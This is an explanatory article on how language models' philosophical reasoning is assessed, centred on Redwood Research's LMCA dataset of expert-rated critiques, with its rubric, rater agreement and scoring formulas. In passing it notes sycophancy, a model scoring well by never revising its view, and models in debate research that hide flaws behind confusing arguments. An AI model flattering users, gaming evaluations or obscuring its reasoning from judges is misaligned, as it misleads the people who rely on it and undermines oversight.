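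Professional philosophers also show such effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. In a typical pair, based on the trolley problem, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley, in one scenario by diverting it towards one person and in the other by pushing someone in front of it. The order affected the philosophers' judgements roughly as much as the other groups'. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

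In a second study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to find a group of philosophers who could resist these effects. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues in question did no better. Making participants wait and consider other ways of describing the case did not help either.

These results make it harder to interpret a model's inconsistency as a lack of philosophical ability. If specialists change their verdicts with the order of the questions, a model that does the same might still be as good as a specialist at analysing arguments. But the philosophers' inconsistency is also a mistake, and there is no reason to want models to copy it. Models are also easier to test, because a researcher can give a model both orders in separate conversations and compare its answers, while a philosopher who has read the scenarios in one order can't forget them.

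### How a model can be consistent and still reason badly

A model can give consistent answers without reasoning about the questions. The table shows how a model would do if it gave every claim the same probability.

| Rule | Always 0.5 | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) is at least P(A and B) | Passes | Passes |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes | Fails |
| P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) | Fails | Passes |

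No constant answer satisfies all three rules, because the second requires it to be 0.5 and the third requires it to be 0. A test with several types of constraint therefore offers some protection against constant answers, unlike a test of the first rule alone.

Something similar may explain an odd result in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), which tested small models on simple facts, such as whether a golden retriever is a dog. A Gemma model with 270 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 81.0% on transitivity and 79.7% on implication, while one about 15 times larger scored only 46.9% and 50.8%. A model that accepts nearly every statement would do well on both tests, since it would accept the conclusion of an inference along with the premises. It would do badly on negation, where it has to reject one of two opposite statements, and the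 small model scored 18.5% there. But the larger model did no better on negation, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Constant answers are a crude way to pass these tests. A model could also pass by applying one bad theory to everything. For example, a model that thought an action is wrong exactly when it is illegal could give the same verdict on a case however anyone described it, and its probabilities could obey every rule above. It would still be wrong about legal cruelty and about breaking unjust laws. Consistency tests would not detect these errors, but a critic could point them out in a sentence.

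Some evidence suggests that models have become more consistent by following one procedure more strictly. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) examined the written reasoning behind models' choices between risky options. Newer models chose the option with the higher expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability) more reliably than older ones. The older models could also do the arithmetic. Miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of any model's departures from expected value, except for GLM's, at 11%. Older models more often departed from expected value because of something in the scenario, while newer ones went more directly to the calculation.

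Whether this is an improvement depends on what the models ignored. If two bets differ only in whether the story is about a farmer or a banker, a model should treat them alike. But if a man would lose his home by losing the bet, the average payoff leaves out something important, and the older models may have been right to consider it. A model that ignored the loss of the home would still count as more consistent if the test's author had decided in advance that the circumstances were irrelevant.

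Consistency tests can also penalise good reasoning. A model may find an important objection in one conversation and miss it in another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* compared several separate continuations of the same partial reasoning and found that models' stated beliefs change meaningfully as they reason. If a model gives free will a probability of 0.6 before it notices an objection and 0.4 afterwards, the second estimate may be better. The mismatch still suggests that the model overlooked something in one of the conversations. But rewarding matching answers could produce a model that never looks for the objection.

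If a test presents the model with an objection and counts any change of view as a failure, a model can score best by never changing its view, even when the objection is sound. A useful test has to distinguish changes made in response to a good argument from changes made to please the user (sycophancy). This requires someone to judge whether the argument was good.

### Surveys of models' opinions

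Researchers and hobbyists have also given models questions from the PhilPapers survey, which asks professional philosophers for their views. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* reports how five models, all since replaced, answered 40 of the questions when asked what they would say if they had opinions. All five gave the compatibilist answer, that free will is compatible with determinism, and all five declined to enter an experience machine like the one in the argument about hedonism.

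Such answers show which views a model tends to express, but they are weak evidence of its ability. Compatibilism was also the most popular view among the philosophers in the 2020 survey, but a model could give that answer because it had studied the arguments carefully or because the answer appeared often in its training data.

The models' reasons are more revealing. On Newcomb's problem, Gemini 1.5 chose both boxes, which is a respectable answer, but its reason misdescribes the problem. Its stated reason was that taking one box assumes that the predictor's past predictions causally influence the present outcome, and that this seems unlikely. The prediction does influence the outcome, because it determines what is in box B. The case for two-boxing is that the agent's *choice* can't influence what is there.

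A survey can also serve as a rough consistency test, with the same danger of seeing contradictions that aren't there. GPT-4o chose the psychological view of personal identity but said teletransportation would be death, even though the copy might behave just like the original. In the post's main comparison, the other models that chose the psychological view and answered the teletransporter question (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5) said the person would survive. GPT-4o could defend both answers with Parfit's narrow version of the view, which requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause. But it didn't mention such a requirement, so it may just have answered the two questions separately.

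DeepSeek-R1's answers on ethics have a clearer problem. It chose deontology and said that rules guide action "even in trolley scenarios", but then gave a "consequentialist justification" for saying that a bystander should divert the trolley. Many deontologists would also divert the trolley, so that verdict is compatible with deontology. But the justification conflicts with what DeepSeek-R1 said about rules, unless it had a further view about when consequences override them.

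Surveys of the most capable models may not be good evidence about which philosophical views are correct. The more capable models in the 2024 study behind DTBench leaned towards evidential decision theory, perhaps because the arguments for it are stronger. But the models learned from much of the same text, and their developers used similar training methods, which could also explain the agreement. Finding the same opinion in more models wouldn't rule this out.

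## Expert ratings of arguments

Philosophers who disagree about free will can still agree that a particular argument about it is bad. LMCA, the dataset that contains the Aunt Dahlia argument, relies on such agreement. It measures how closely a model's ratings of critiques match experts' ratings.

Cooper and colleagues base this approach on the claim that people can evaluate arguments about conceptual questions even when they can't establish the answers. They make the claim more specific in three ways:

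- Evaluating a philosophical argument is easier, and less subjective, than evaluating the conclusion.
- An argument is easier to evaluate in context, next to the claims and considerations that it responds to.
- Rating one aspect of an argument, such as how important its target is, is sometimes easier than rating the whole.

They also claim that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions, since people typically form views on philosophical topics by considering arguments.

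The example is a debate about utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should produce as much total wellbeing as possible. Alice proposes the theory, and Bob raises two objections. The trolley objection is that people's intuitions about cases like the runaway trolley seem to depend on more than the consequences. The infinity objection is that utilitarianism has a problem if the amount of wellbeing is infinite, because the total may then be the same whatever anyone does.

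People with opposite views of utilitarianism can agree on much about these objections. Both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. If she has said that she is only defending utilitarianism for a finite world, the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant. If she has already discussed the theory's counterintuitive implications, a brief statement of the trolley objection adds little. The trolley objection is more central, since it challenges the idea that only consequences matter. But it always depends on intuitions, whereas Bob can easily state the infinity objection in a form that is hard to argue with.

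Cooper and colleagues concede that their main claim is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mainly teach arguments. This only partly supports LMCA's use of raters, who have to estimate how much an objection weakens a position. A utilitarian and a critic may both think the trolley objection deserves a textbook chapter and still disagree about how much it weakens utilitarianism.

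Raters' own views on disputed questions can also affect their ratings. If a position depends entirely on the claim that God exists, and a critique simply denies that claim, the rater has to take a side. Some critiques depend on an imaginary case meant to provoke an intuition, and raters who share that intuition are likely to be more impressed.

One pair of texts in the dataset shows why context helps. The position is that selecting for a deaf child during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, according to which, roughly, an act can only be bad if it is bad for someone. The deaf child would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say who is worse off. Many people find such views compelling, but they also have some strange implications. A rater who considers only the critique would call it fairly strong, while one who also considers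 the standard replies would score it lower. If the position had discussed person-affecting views, raters would have had a clearer idea of how much background knowledge to assume.

### Earlier datasets of rated arguments

Researchers had been collecting ratings of arguments for years before LMCA, mostly from crowd workers. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) presents 30,497 arguments, each 35 to 210 characters long, on 71 controversial topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. Ten people read each argument and answered yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stands in a speech on the topic, whatever their own opinion.

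One argument with the highest possible score was "racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor". It is clear and would work well in a speech, but it asserts that the practice is unfair without saying why, and a defender of racial profiling would dispute that claim.

The annotators' average agreement about quality, measured by kappa, was 0.12, only slightly better than chance. Their agreement about whether an argument was for or against the topic was 0.83, so they were evidently reading the arguments. Combining ten answers produces a more useful score than any single answer. But when Gretz and colleagues split each argument's annotators into two groups of five, the correlation between the groups' scores was only 0.42. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), an earlier project that asked the same question, also names subjectivity as a barrier and uses many annotators to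 compensate.

"Quality" has meant different things in different datasets. *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (2022) compares several of them. In one, the top score means an argument is easy to interpret. In another, annotators chose the more convincing of two arguments.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 argument quality datasets. It distinguishes an argument's logical quality (whether its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion) from its rhetorical quality (whether it persuades the audience) and its dialectical quality (whether it helps to resolve a disagreement). Rhetorical quality has attracted particular interest, probably because it has practical uses and because users of sites such as Reddit's ChangeMyView already rate how persuasive they find each other's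 arguments.

Persuasiveness is a poor standard for finding philosophically sloppy answers, because such answers sound reasonable by definition. Ratings of competitive debates, even those by experienced judges, have a similar problem, because a speaker can win with an argument that would fail on a second reading. *DebateBench* (2025) contains transcripts of prestigious debates with the speakers' scores, and the prompt in *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) places a model judge in the audience for a speech that aims to persuade. LMCA includes 18 positions adapted from DebateBench, but its own experts rated the objections to those positions.

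Cooper and colleagues also criticise the crowd-rated datasets because the arguments in them are only a sentence or two long and receive a single score. LMCA has longer texts, more detailed ratings and expert raters, but it is much smaller than the dataset of Gretz and colleagues and represents far fewer people's judgements.

Romberg and colleagues would object to treating any such ratings as an answer key. They think several assessments of an argument can be valid at once, so researchers should preserve the differences between raters instead of averaging the ratings. Only 24 of the datasets they reviewed include individual ratings. LMCA includes them, along with the ratings that experts gave before discussing their disagreements. Using ratings as an answer key is also easier to justify when raters have detailed instructions than when each rater has to decide what makes a good speech.

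### Building LMCA

The dataset has grown since the original paper, so results from 2025 and 2026 don't always use the same set of arguments.

| | Paper dated September 2025 | Version of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |

The positions range from single lines to essays many pages long, on topics including decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. In the 2025 version, 168 came from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models were the main authors of 68. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework and 28 from other datasets. The researchers wrote 27 by hand, a few with help from a model.

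Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in that version. To choose many of these, the researchers had models generate a large number of critiques, had their best judge models rate them all, and picked those whose ratings varied most between judges. They added some critiques that the judges rated highly, including some that didn't deserve it. Finally, they selected by hand for variety and interest.

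A critique that every judge recognises as bad can't show which judge is better. When judges disagree about a critique, at least one of them is wrong, so selecting for disagreement makes the test more informative. It also makes the critiques less typical of what models write, and a judge's accuracy on them is probably lower than it would be on an ordinary sample.

Raters need 5 to 15 minutes for a short text and can need more than half an hour for a long one. The researchers hid the source of each critique because raters might mark it down if they knew a model had written it. Some early ratings predate this rule, and raters could often tell the source from the style anyway.

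When experts gave a critique very different ratings, they discussed it. A rater who had overlooked something, such as another way to read the position, could then add a revised rating and explain the change.

Emery Cooper, the main rater, also checked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest judge models. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it misses those that she and the models share. If she corrects only mistakes that the models didn't make, the revised ratings will agree with the models somewhat more than if she had checked randomly chosen ratings.

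The dataset is not public. According to Epoch AI, researchers can request access from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation whose team created it. Restricting access makes developers less likely to train on the test by accident, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to look for bad ratings.

### The rubric

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Question for the rater |
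|---|---|
| Centrality | How bad would it be for the position if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader tell what the critique is arguing? |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument? |
| Single issue | Does the critique focus on one issue? |
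| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

A low score for dead weight is good. The single-issue score is descriptive, so raising two independent problems doesn't make a critique worse.

#### Centrality and strength

Centrality measures how much of the position depends on the claims the critique attacks. Suppose an author argues that A and B each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish C. The chance that at least one is true is 75%. If a critic refutes A, the chance of C falls by a third, to 50%, so a critique of A alone has a centrality of about 1/3.

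Strength measures how successful the attack is. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. If someone found a position completely convincing, a critique that scores 0.5 on both should reduce their confidence in it from 100% to 75%.

This product also prevents a critic from losing credit for a good objection by adding a bad one. Suppose a position uses historical evidence and a moral premise. Refuting the evidence would weaken the position by 40%, and refuting both would destroy it. The table compares a critic who only refutes the evidence with one who also attacks the moral premise but fails to refute it.

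| | Centrality | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the evidence | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Attacks the evidence and the moral premise | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The position is in equal trouble either way. The failed attack may still lower the critique's correctness and overall scores.

The centrality and strength scores are often ambiguous on their own. For example, a critic might show that a voting system fails an unimportant criterion and claim that this makes it a bad system. A rater could say that the critique is a weak attack on the system's merits (high centrality, low strength) or that it proves a minor point (low centrality, high strength). The product of the scores is low either way, so Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they compare ratings, although raters still find it helpful to think about the two parts separately.

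#### True critiques that refute nothing

Correctness measures whether the statements in a critique are true, so a critique can get a perfect score for it without weakening the position. For example, if an author recommends a policy because of some advantage, a critic might reply that the policy could have downsides. This is true of almost any policy, and the author surely knew it. Under the rubric, such a point counts as "priced in" and gets a strength of 0 unless the critic names a downside. It would be a better reply to an author who claimed that *every* policy with the advantage is worth pursuing, because that author does seem to have forgotten about downsides.

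Conversely, a critique can completely refute a position and still include false statements. The critic may give one decisive argument and then illustrate it with a bad example, which lowers the correctness score but leaves the argument just as decisive. Only a critique with no true statements is certain to have a strength of 0.

If raters aren't sure whether a statement is true, they enter how confident they are that it is. They are supposed to check mathematical and logical claims when practical, and empirical claims only when that is easy.

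#### Appeals to authority

The remark that most philosophers reject dualism receives a strength of 0 as a critique of dualism. This rule is surprising because strength is supposed to measure how much a reader should change their mind, and learning that most experts reject a view is usually some reason to doubt it.

The rule makes more sense as part of a test of reasoning. Reporting what most philosophers think doesn't identify a flaw in the author's argument, and an author who has read the literature already knows what they think. If the rubric gave credit for such reports, a model could also score well by remembering which views are popular. The critic can still mention the majority view, but gets no credit for strength without an argument against dualism.

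#### Dead weight and clarity

Dead weight is material that doesn't argue for anything relevant, clarify the critique or provide useful information. Suppose an author argues that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, is plausible. A critic gives a reason to think it implausible, then adds that the real problems with AI are bias and poor generalisation. That second point is dead weight unless the author suggested that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem.

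A bad argument, such as a fallacy or an appeal to authority, loses marks for strength but doesn't count as dead weight, because it is at least an attempt to criticise the position. To tell a failed argument from dead weight, raters consider whether a reasonable person might think the point threatened the position, and whether the critic seems to think so. A complaint about an author's emotional language is usually dead weight, but it can be relevant if the critic is explaining that the author uses such language in place of an argument.

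The clarity score measures whether a patient reader can work out exactly what a text says, not how easy it is to read. A dense but rigorous proof would normally score 1. A fluent critique would score lower if its claims remained vague after several readings. The rubric includes clarity partly because of a known problem in AI debate research, where a model can make an argument so confusing that a judge can't find the mistake in it.

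#### The overall score

Raters multiply centrality by strength, then adjust the result for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material. Good writing and an original idea might raise a score from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation might receive only 0.5 if the rest of the critic's text is confused and inaccurate.

Raters should take both texts fairly literally. If the position has more than one plausible reading, they give extra weight to the reading on which the critique does worse. A critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings gets a very low score. This discourages critics from choosing the reading that is easiest to attack, though it seems harsh on a critic who has found a real problem with a badly written text.

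Raters also shouldn't mark down an objection because they have heard it before. They are meant to imagine someone who finds the position convincing and hasn't yet considered any objections.

### The approval-voting critique

In one of the positions, the author defends approval voting, where people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The author argues that the system is simple, lets voters "honestly express their preferences without resorting to strategic voting", stops similar candidates from splitting the vote, and encourages a more diverse field.

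The critique is a counterexample to the author's claim about strategic voting, which was that approval voting lets people decide on their own vote without thinking about how others will vote. Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally, slightly prefers A, and hates C. The most natural way to express this is to vote for both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and worried that B might beat A, voting for B can only hurt A, so she should vote for A alone. She therefore has to think about how other people will vote to decide on her own vote.

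Emery Cooper gave the critique these scores:

| Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Clarity | Dead weight | Single issue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The centrality score is in the middle because the author calls the lack of strategic voting a key advantage, but the other advantages would remain without it. The strength score is fairly high because situations like Alice's are common, but it is less than 1, presumably because the author can fall back on a weaker claim. As the critic admits, voting for A alone is still honest in one sense, since Alice does prefer A to both of the others.

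The product of 0.50 and 0.67 is about 0.34, very close to the overall score. The critique is entirely true, clear and free of padding, but it weakens the case for approval voting by only about a third.

Another rater gave quite different scores from Cooper's, with a centrality of 0.34 and a strength of 0.94. The product of these two scores is 0.32, and the overall score was again 0.35. The raters seem to have agreed about how much damage the critique did, despite disagreeing about how to describe its target.

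A judge model has to make the same distinctions. Its overall score might be 0.9 if based only on the critique being accurate and well argued, but 0.1 if based only on approval voting having other advantages.

### Shortcuts and gaps in the dataset

Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could do well on LMCA without understanding the arguments. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the long critiques the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A judge could therefore learn to give low scores to anything that sounds like a chatbot and high scores to anything that sounds like the researchers. Hiding the names of the sources doesn't prevent this, because the style of the text remains.

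Untrained judges may make the opposite mistake. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the language model Qwen 3.6-27B rated critiques that an expert had rated at 0.1 or below. Before any training on LMCA, it gave at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by models (about 17 of 58) and 10% of those written by people (about 4 of 42). The size of the gap is uncertain because these numbers are small.

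The model may have overrated other models' critiques because of their fluent and confident style. But the way the researchers selected the critiques could also produce a gap. They deliberately included some model-written critiques that judge models had overrated, so it is not surprising that another judge model overrated them too. The researchers consider this selection effect fairly weak, since nobody chose the critiques to mislead Qwen in particular.

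If a judge improves after training on LMCA, researchers can rewrite the critiques in different words to check whether it has merely learned to recognise a style. In the Qwen experiment, the improvement remained after the rewriting, so the judge hadn't just memorised particular phrases. It might still have used features that paraphrasing doesn't change, such as the number of points a critique makes or their order. A dataset with more good critiques by models and more long, bad ones by people would make such shortcuts less useful.

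Another limitation is that many positions have too few critiques. In the 2025 version, 163 of the 442 had only one. Comparing critiques of the same position is a good way to test a judge, because the topic and the difficulty of the text stay the same. A position with a single critique can't be used for this, and one with several bad critiques is not much better, because their ratings differ only slightly and the differences may not mean much. Relatively few positions have critiques that range from bad to excellent.

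Vague critiques are also hard to rate. Cooper and colleagues say that models sometimes seem to make a correct point "by accident" and then write something that shows they haven't understood it. An expert who already knows the good version of the objection may read it into the text and give the model too much credit. The researchers suggest using more positions where a successful critique has to spell out a complicated argument, because a rater is unlikely to read such an argument into a few vague sentences.

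Finally, the ratings depend heavily on one person. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version. Other experts rated some of the same critiques, but the totals imply that at least 782 of the 1,461 have a rating from only one person. On those critiques, a judge model scores better by predicting that person's opinion, and would lose points for noticing a mistake in their reasoning.

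## Rater agreement, scoring and model results

A model's score on LMCA means little if other experts would have rated the critiques very differently from Emery Cooper. To check, Cooper and colleagues had up to six people rate the same critiques independently and then discuss their disagreements. They measured the differences between ratings with the same formula they use to score models.

### Measuring the distance between two ratings

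Each rating consists of seven numbers. The researchers compare two ratings using a formula they call the custom weighted loss, which gives a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It multiplies the absolute difference on each part of the rating by a weight and adds up the results. For centrality and strength, the formula uses their product instead of either number separately.

The table shows this calculation for Claude Opus 4's rating of the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument. The objection in that critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought".

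| | Emery Cooper | Opus 4 | Difference | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 0.73 |

Opus 4 agreed with Cooper that the critique is clear, free of padding and about a single issue. A reader could judge all three without knowing whether the objection works. The entire loss comes from Opus 4's mistaken view that the objection works.

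Two experts can be much closer than this even when some of their scores look different. The two ratings of the approval-voting critique compared earlier had strength scores of 0.67 and 0.94, but the loss is only about 0.013.

If the human rater gives a critique a clarity score below 0.5, the loss is simply half the difference in overall scores plus half the difference in clarity scores. A rater who can't work out what a critic means can't meaningfully score strength or correctness, so there is little point in testing whether a model can reproduce those scores.

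### How closely the experts agreed

The main validation study used a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's ratings at this stage. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the study, but the others usually did and may have rated these more carefully than other critiques.

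The raters then discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings, over seven to eight hours in two meetings and some further discussion in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the arguments, not just because other people disagreed. The table shows how far the experts' ratings were from the average of everyone's final ratings. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the best judge model at the time.

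| | Critiques that everyone rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.153 | 0.169 |

Before the discussion, the expert furthest from the average on the shared critiques was only slightly closer to it than GPT-5 was. The samples are small, with a margin of error of 0.036 for GPT-5's score of 0.153 and up to 0.073 for the experts' initial ratings. After the discussion, every expert was much closer to the average than GPT-5 was.

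This comparison favors the experts over GPT-5, because the average includes their own final ratings but not GPT-5's. If four people rate a critique and one rating is 0.2 away from the average of the other three, it is only 0.15 away from the average of all four.

A fairer comparison uses Cooper's first ratings as the standard and measures whether other experts or GPT-5 came closer to them. For each expert, the researchers made this comparison on all the critiques that both the expert and Cooper had rated.

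| Expert | Critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

All three experts' ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. However, all three experts worked with her on the dataset, and people who spend months discussing arguments together may come to share opinions about them. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. A harder test would be to give the rubric to philosophers who have never met the team.

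Some of the initial disagreement was due to ordinary slips. Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked nearly all of her ratings, which reduced their distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best judge models' ratings while rechecking, but the researchers had the impression that these helped very little compared with simply checking again.

Slips in the human ratings limit how well any model can score. If the final average is taken as the truth, a judge that reproduced it exactly would still have a loss of about 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings and about 0.079 against her rechecked ones. GPT-5's loss on the same critiques was 0.206 against her first ratings, about 0.08 higher than that judge's. The researchers concluded in 2025 that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance, and planned to add harder arguments and more critiques with a second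 or rechecked rating.

### Why they disagreed

Differences in interpretation were perhaps the largest source of disagreements that were hard to resolve. For example, one position is a blog post by Oesterheld about whether pragmatists, who care only about questions that affect what to do, can ignore puzzles about their own place in the world. Raters could read the post as concluding only that these puzzles still matter, or as also defending pragmatism. A critique of the post's pragmatist starting point is much more central on the second reading.

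Raters also disagreed about how much detail a critic has to give to refute a position. Large disagreements about correctness were often trivial by comparison, because the raters had misjudged the proportion of true statements by eye and quickly agreed on a better number.

The researchers found that strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 are hard to pin down. When two raters differed by less than 0.3 in this range, they sometimes couldn't identify a reason. Differences near the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 against 0.1, usually had a clear explanation. A model that gives 0.5 where an expert gives 0.6 may therefore not have made a mistake.

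Raters also disagreed about how much background knowledge to assume, as in the example of the deaf child and IVF. They had to guess which points were "priced in", meaning so obvious to anyone who held the position that making them earned no credit.

One position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. The critic replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners shouldn't override that right for the sake of equality. The critique's four overall ratings were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. Anyone who proposes relocating households presumably knows that people value this choice but thinks equality matters more. The critic doesn't argue against that ranking, which counts in favour of a low score. On the other hand, the position's author never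 mentions the choice, so a reader convinced by the proposal might not have thought about it.

Raters' intuitions also affected their scores, though much less often than differences of interpretation did. In the clearest example, the position was that people without money are as free as anyone else and merely less able to use their freedom, because only active interference by others can make someone unfree.

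The critic compares two people. One was born without legs. The other's legs were removed right after birth by a government that picks people arbitrarily for this. Both have lived with the same constraint for almost their whole lives, and neither could do anything about it. The critic finds it odd to call the first person free to walk but unable to, and the second unfree to walk.

| | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
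|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The raters agreed completely about what the critique attacks but disagreed about whether the comparison is convincing. Someone who thinks the government has taken away the second person's freedom, and that nobody has taken away the first person's, will see the case as an illustration of the author's view, while someone else will see it as a counterexample. For such claims, the rubric advises raters to combine their own sense of what is intuitive with a guess about what the average person would think, and raters can differ on both. The custom loss between Oesterheld's rating and Cooper's is about 0.40, more than half of Opus 4's loss on the Aunt Dahlia critique.

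### What the unresolved cases imply

The discussions reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to a difference of at most 0.3 between any two raters. Three of the 52 critiques were exceptions: those about freedom and housing, and one where the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible.

The last two are partly problems with the texts. If the housing proposal had included a paragraph on freedom of residence, the raters would have known whether its author had considered the objection, and a clearer text would have left less room for rival interpretations. The freedom critique is a more serious problem for the claim that arguments can be rated objectively. A rater could not learn from extra context whether the two people are equally free, because that is close to what the author and the critic are arguing about. Imaginary cases like this are common in moral philosophy,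 so a dataset that covered only ethics might have a higher rate of such disagreements than 3 in 52.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions can make the task substantially less subjective, but not fully objective. The study shows that some subjectivity remains. Its evidence that rating arguments reduces subjectivity is weaker, because the raters didn't also score the conclusions for comparison. The best evidence for a reduction is that raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it.

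The limit of 0.3 is also quite generous. It would allow one rater to think that an objection does moderate damage to a position (0.35) and another to think it is a serious problem (0.65). The ratings are more useful for telling good critiques from bad ones than for comparing two mediocre ones.

### Why squared error is a poor score

A common way to compare a model's ratings with human ones is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. Its drawback here is that a judge can improve its score by giving ratings closer to the middle of the scale. Suppose every human rating is either 0 or 1. The table shows the squared error of a judge that tells good critiques from bad ones 80% or 60% of the time, depending on how close its ratings are to the middle.

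| Accuracy | Always answers 0 or 1 | Moderates its answers | Always answers 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 (answers 0.2 or 0.8) | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 (answers 0.4 or 0.6) | 0.25 |

The judge makes the same mistakes in the first two columns. Moderate answers score better because errors are squared, so an error of 1 counts 25 times as much as an error of 0.2. At 60% accuracy, the judge would score better by ignoring the critiques and answering 0.5 every time than by giving definite verdicts.

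Squared error rewards moderate ratings, but LMCA is mainly meant to test whether a model can tell which critiques are better. In 2025, only a few leading models had a lower squared error on the overall score than a judge who gave every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3. Many of the other models may have ranked critiques quite well but had higher errors because their ratings were too extreme or too high.

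A model can also score well by luck. Suppose two judges ignore what the critiques say, and one rates every critique 0.3 while the other rates every critique 0.6. If the average human rating is 0.3, the first judge's mean squared error is 0.09 lower.

The custom loss uses absolute differences, which removes the reward for timidity in the example above. A judge with 80% accuracy would have an average error of 0.20 with definite answers and 0.32 with moderate ones. But the two judges who understand nothing would still get different scores, and when most critiques are bad, a judge can make an important mistake and still have a low average error. Suppose a position has one excellent critique, which humans rate at 1, and 19 worthless ones, which they rate at 0. One judge rates the excellent critique at 1 and the others at 0.1, so its average error is 0.095. Another judge rates all 20 at 0. It misses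 the only good critique, but its average error is just 0.05.

### Scoring the order of critiques

The researchers' other measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, avoids these problems by looking only at the order in which a model ranks critiques of the same position. For each pair of critiques that the human rates differently:

- If the model puts them in the same order as the human, the loss is 0.
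- If it puts them in the opposite order, the loss is the difference between the two human ratings.
- If it gives them the same rating, the loss is half that difference.

(The formula for ties in the 2025 paper uses the difference between the model's ratings, which is always zero for a tie. The accompanying example uses half the human difference, which is evidently what the researchers meant.)

Suppose that a human gives three critiques ratings of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2.

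| Pair | Human ratings | Model ratings | Same order? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.8 | No | 0.5 |
| First and third | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2 | Yes | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | Yes | 0 |

The error for this position is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.167. The researchers calculate this error for each position and average the results. A judge that gave all three critiques the same rating would have an error of 0.267, whichever rating it chose, so guessing the average quality of the critiques gives it no advantage.

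Because mistakes are weighted by the difference between the human ratings, putting a close pair in the wrong order carries little penalty. If the human ratings are 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty is only 0.02. That is reasonable, because the raters found it hard to justify small differences in the middle of the scale.

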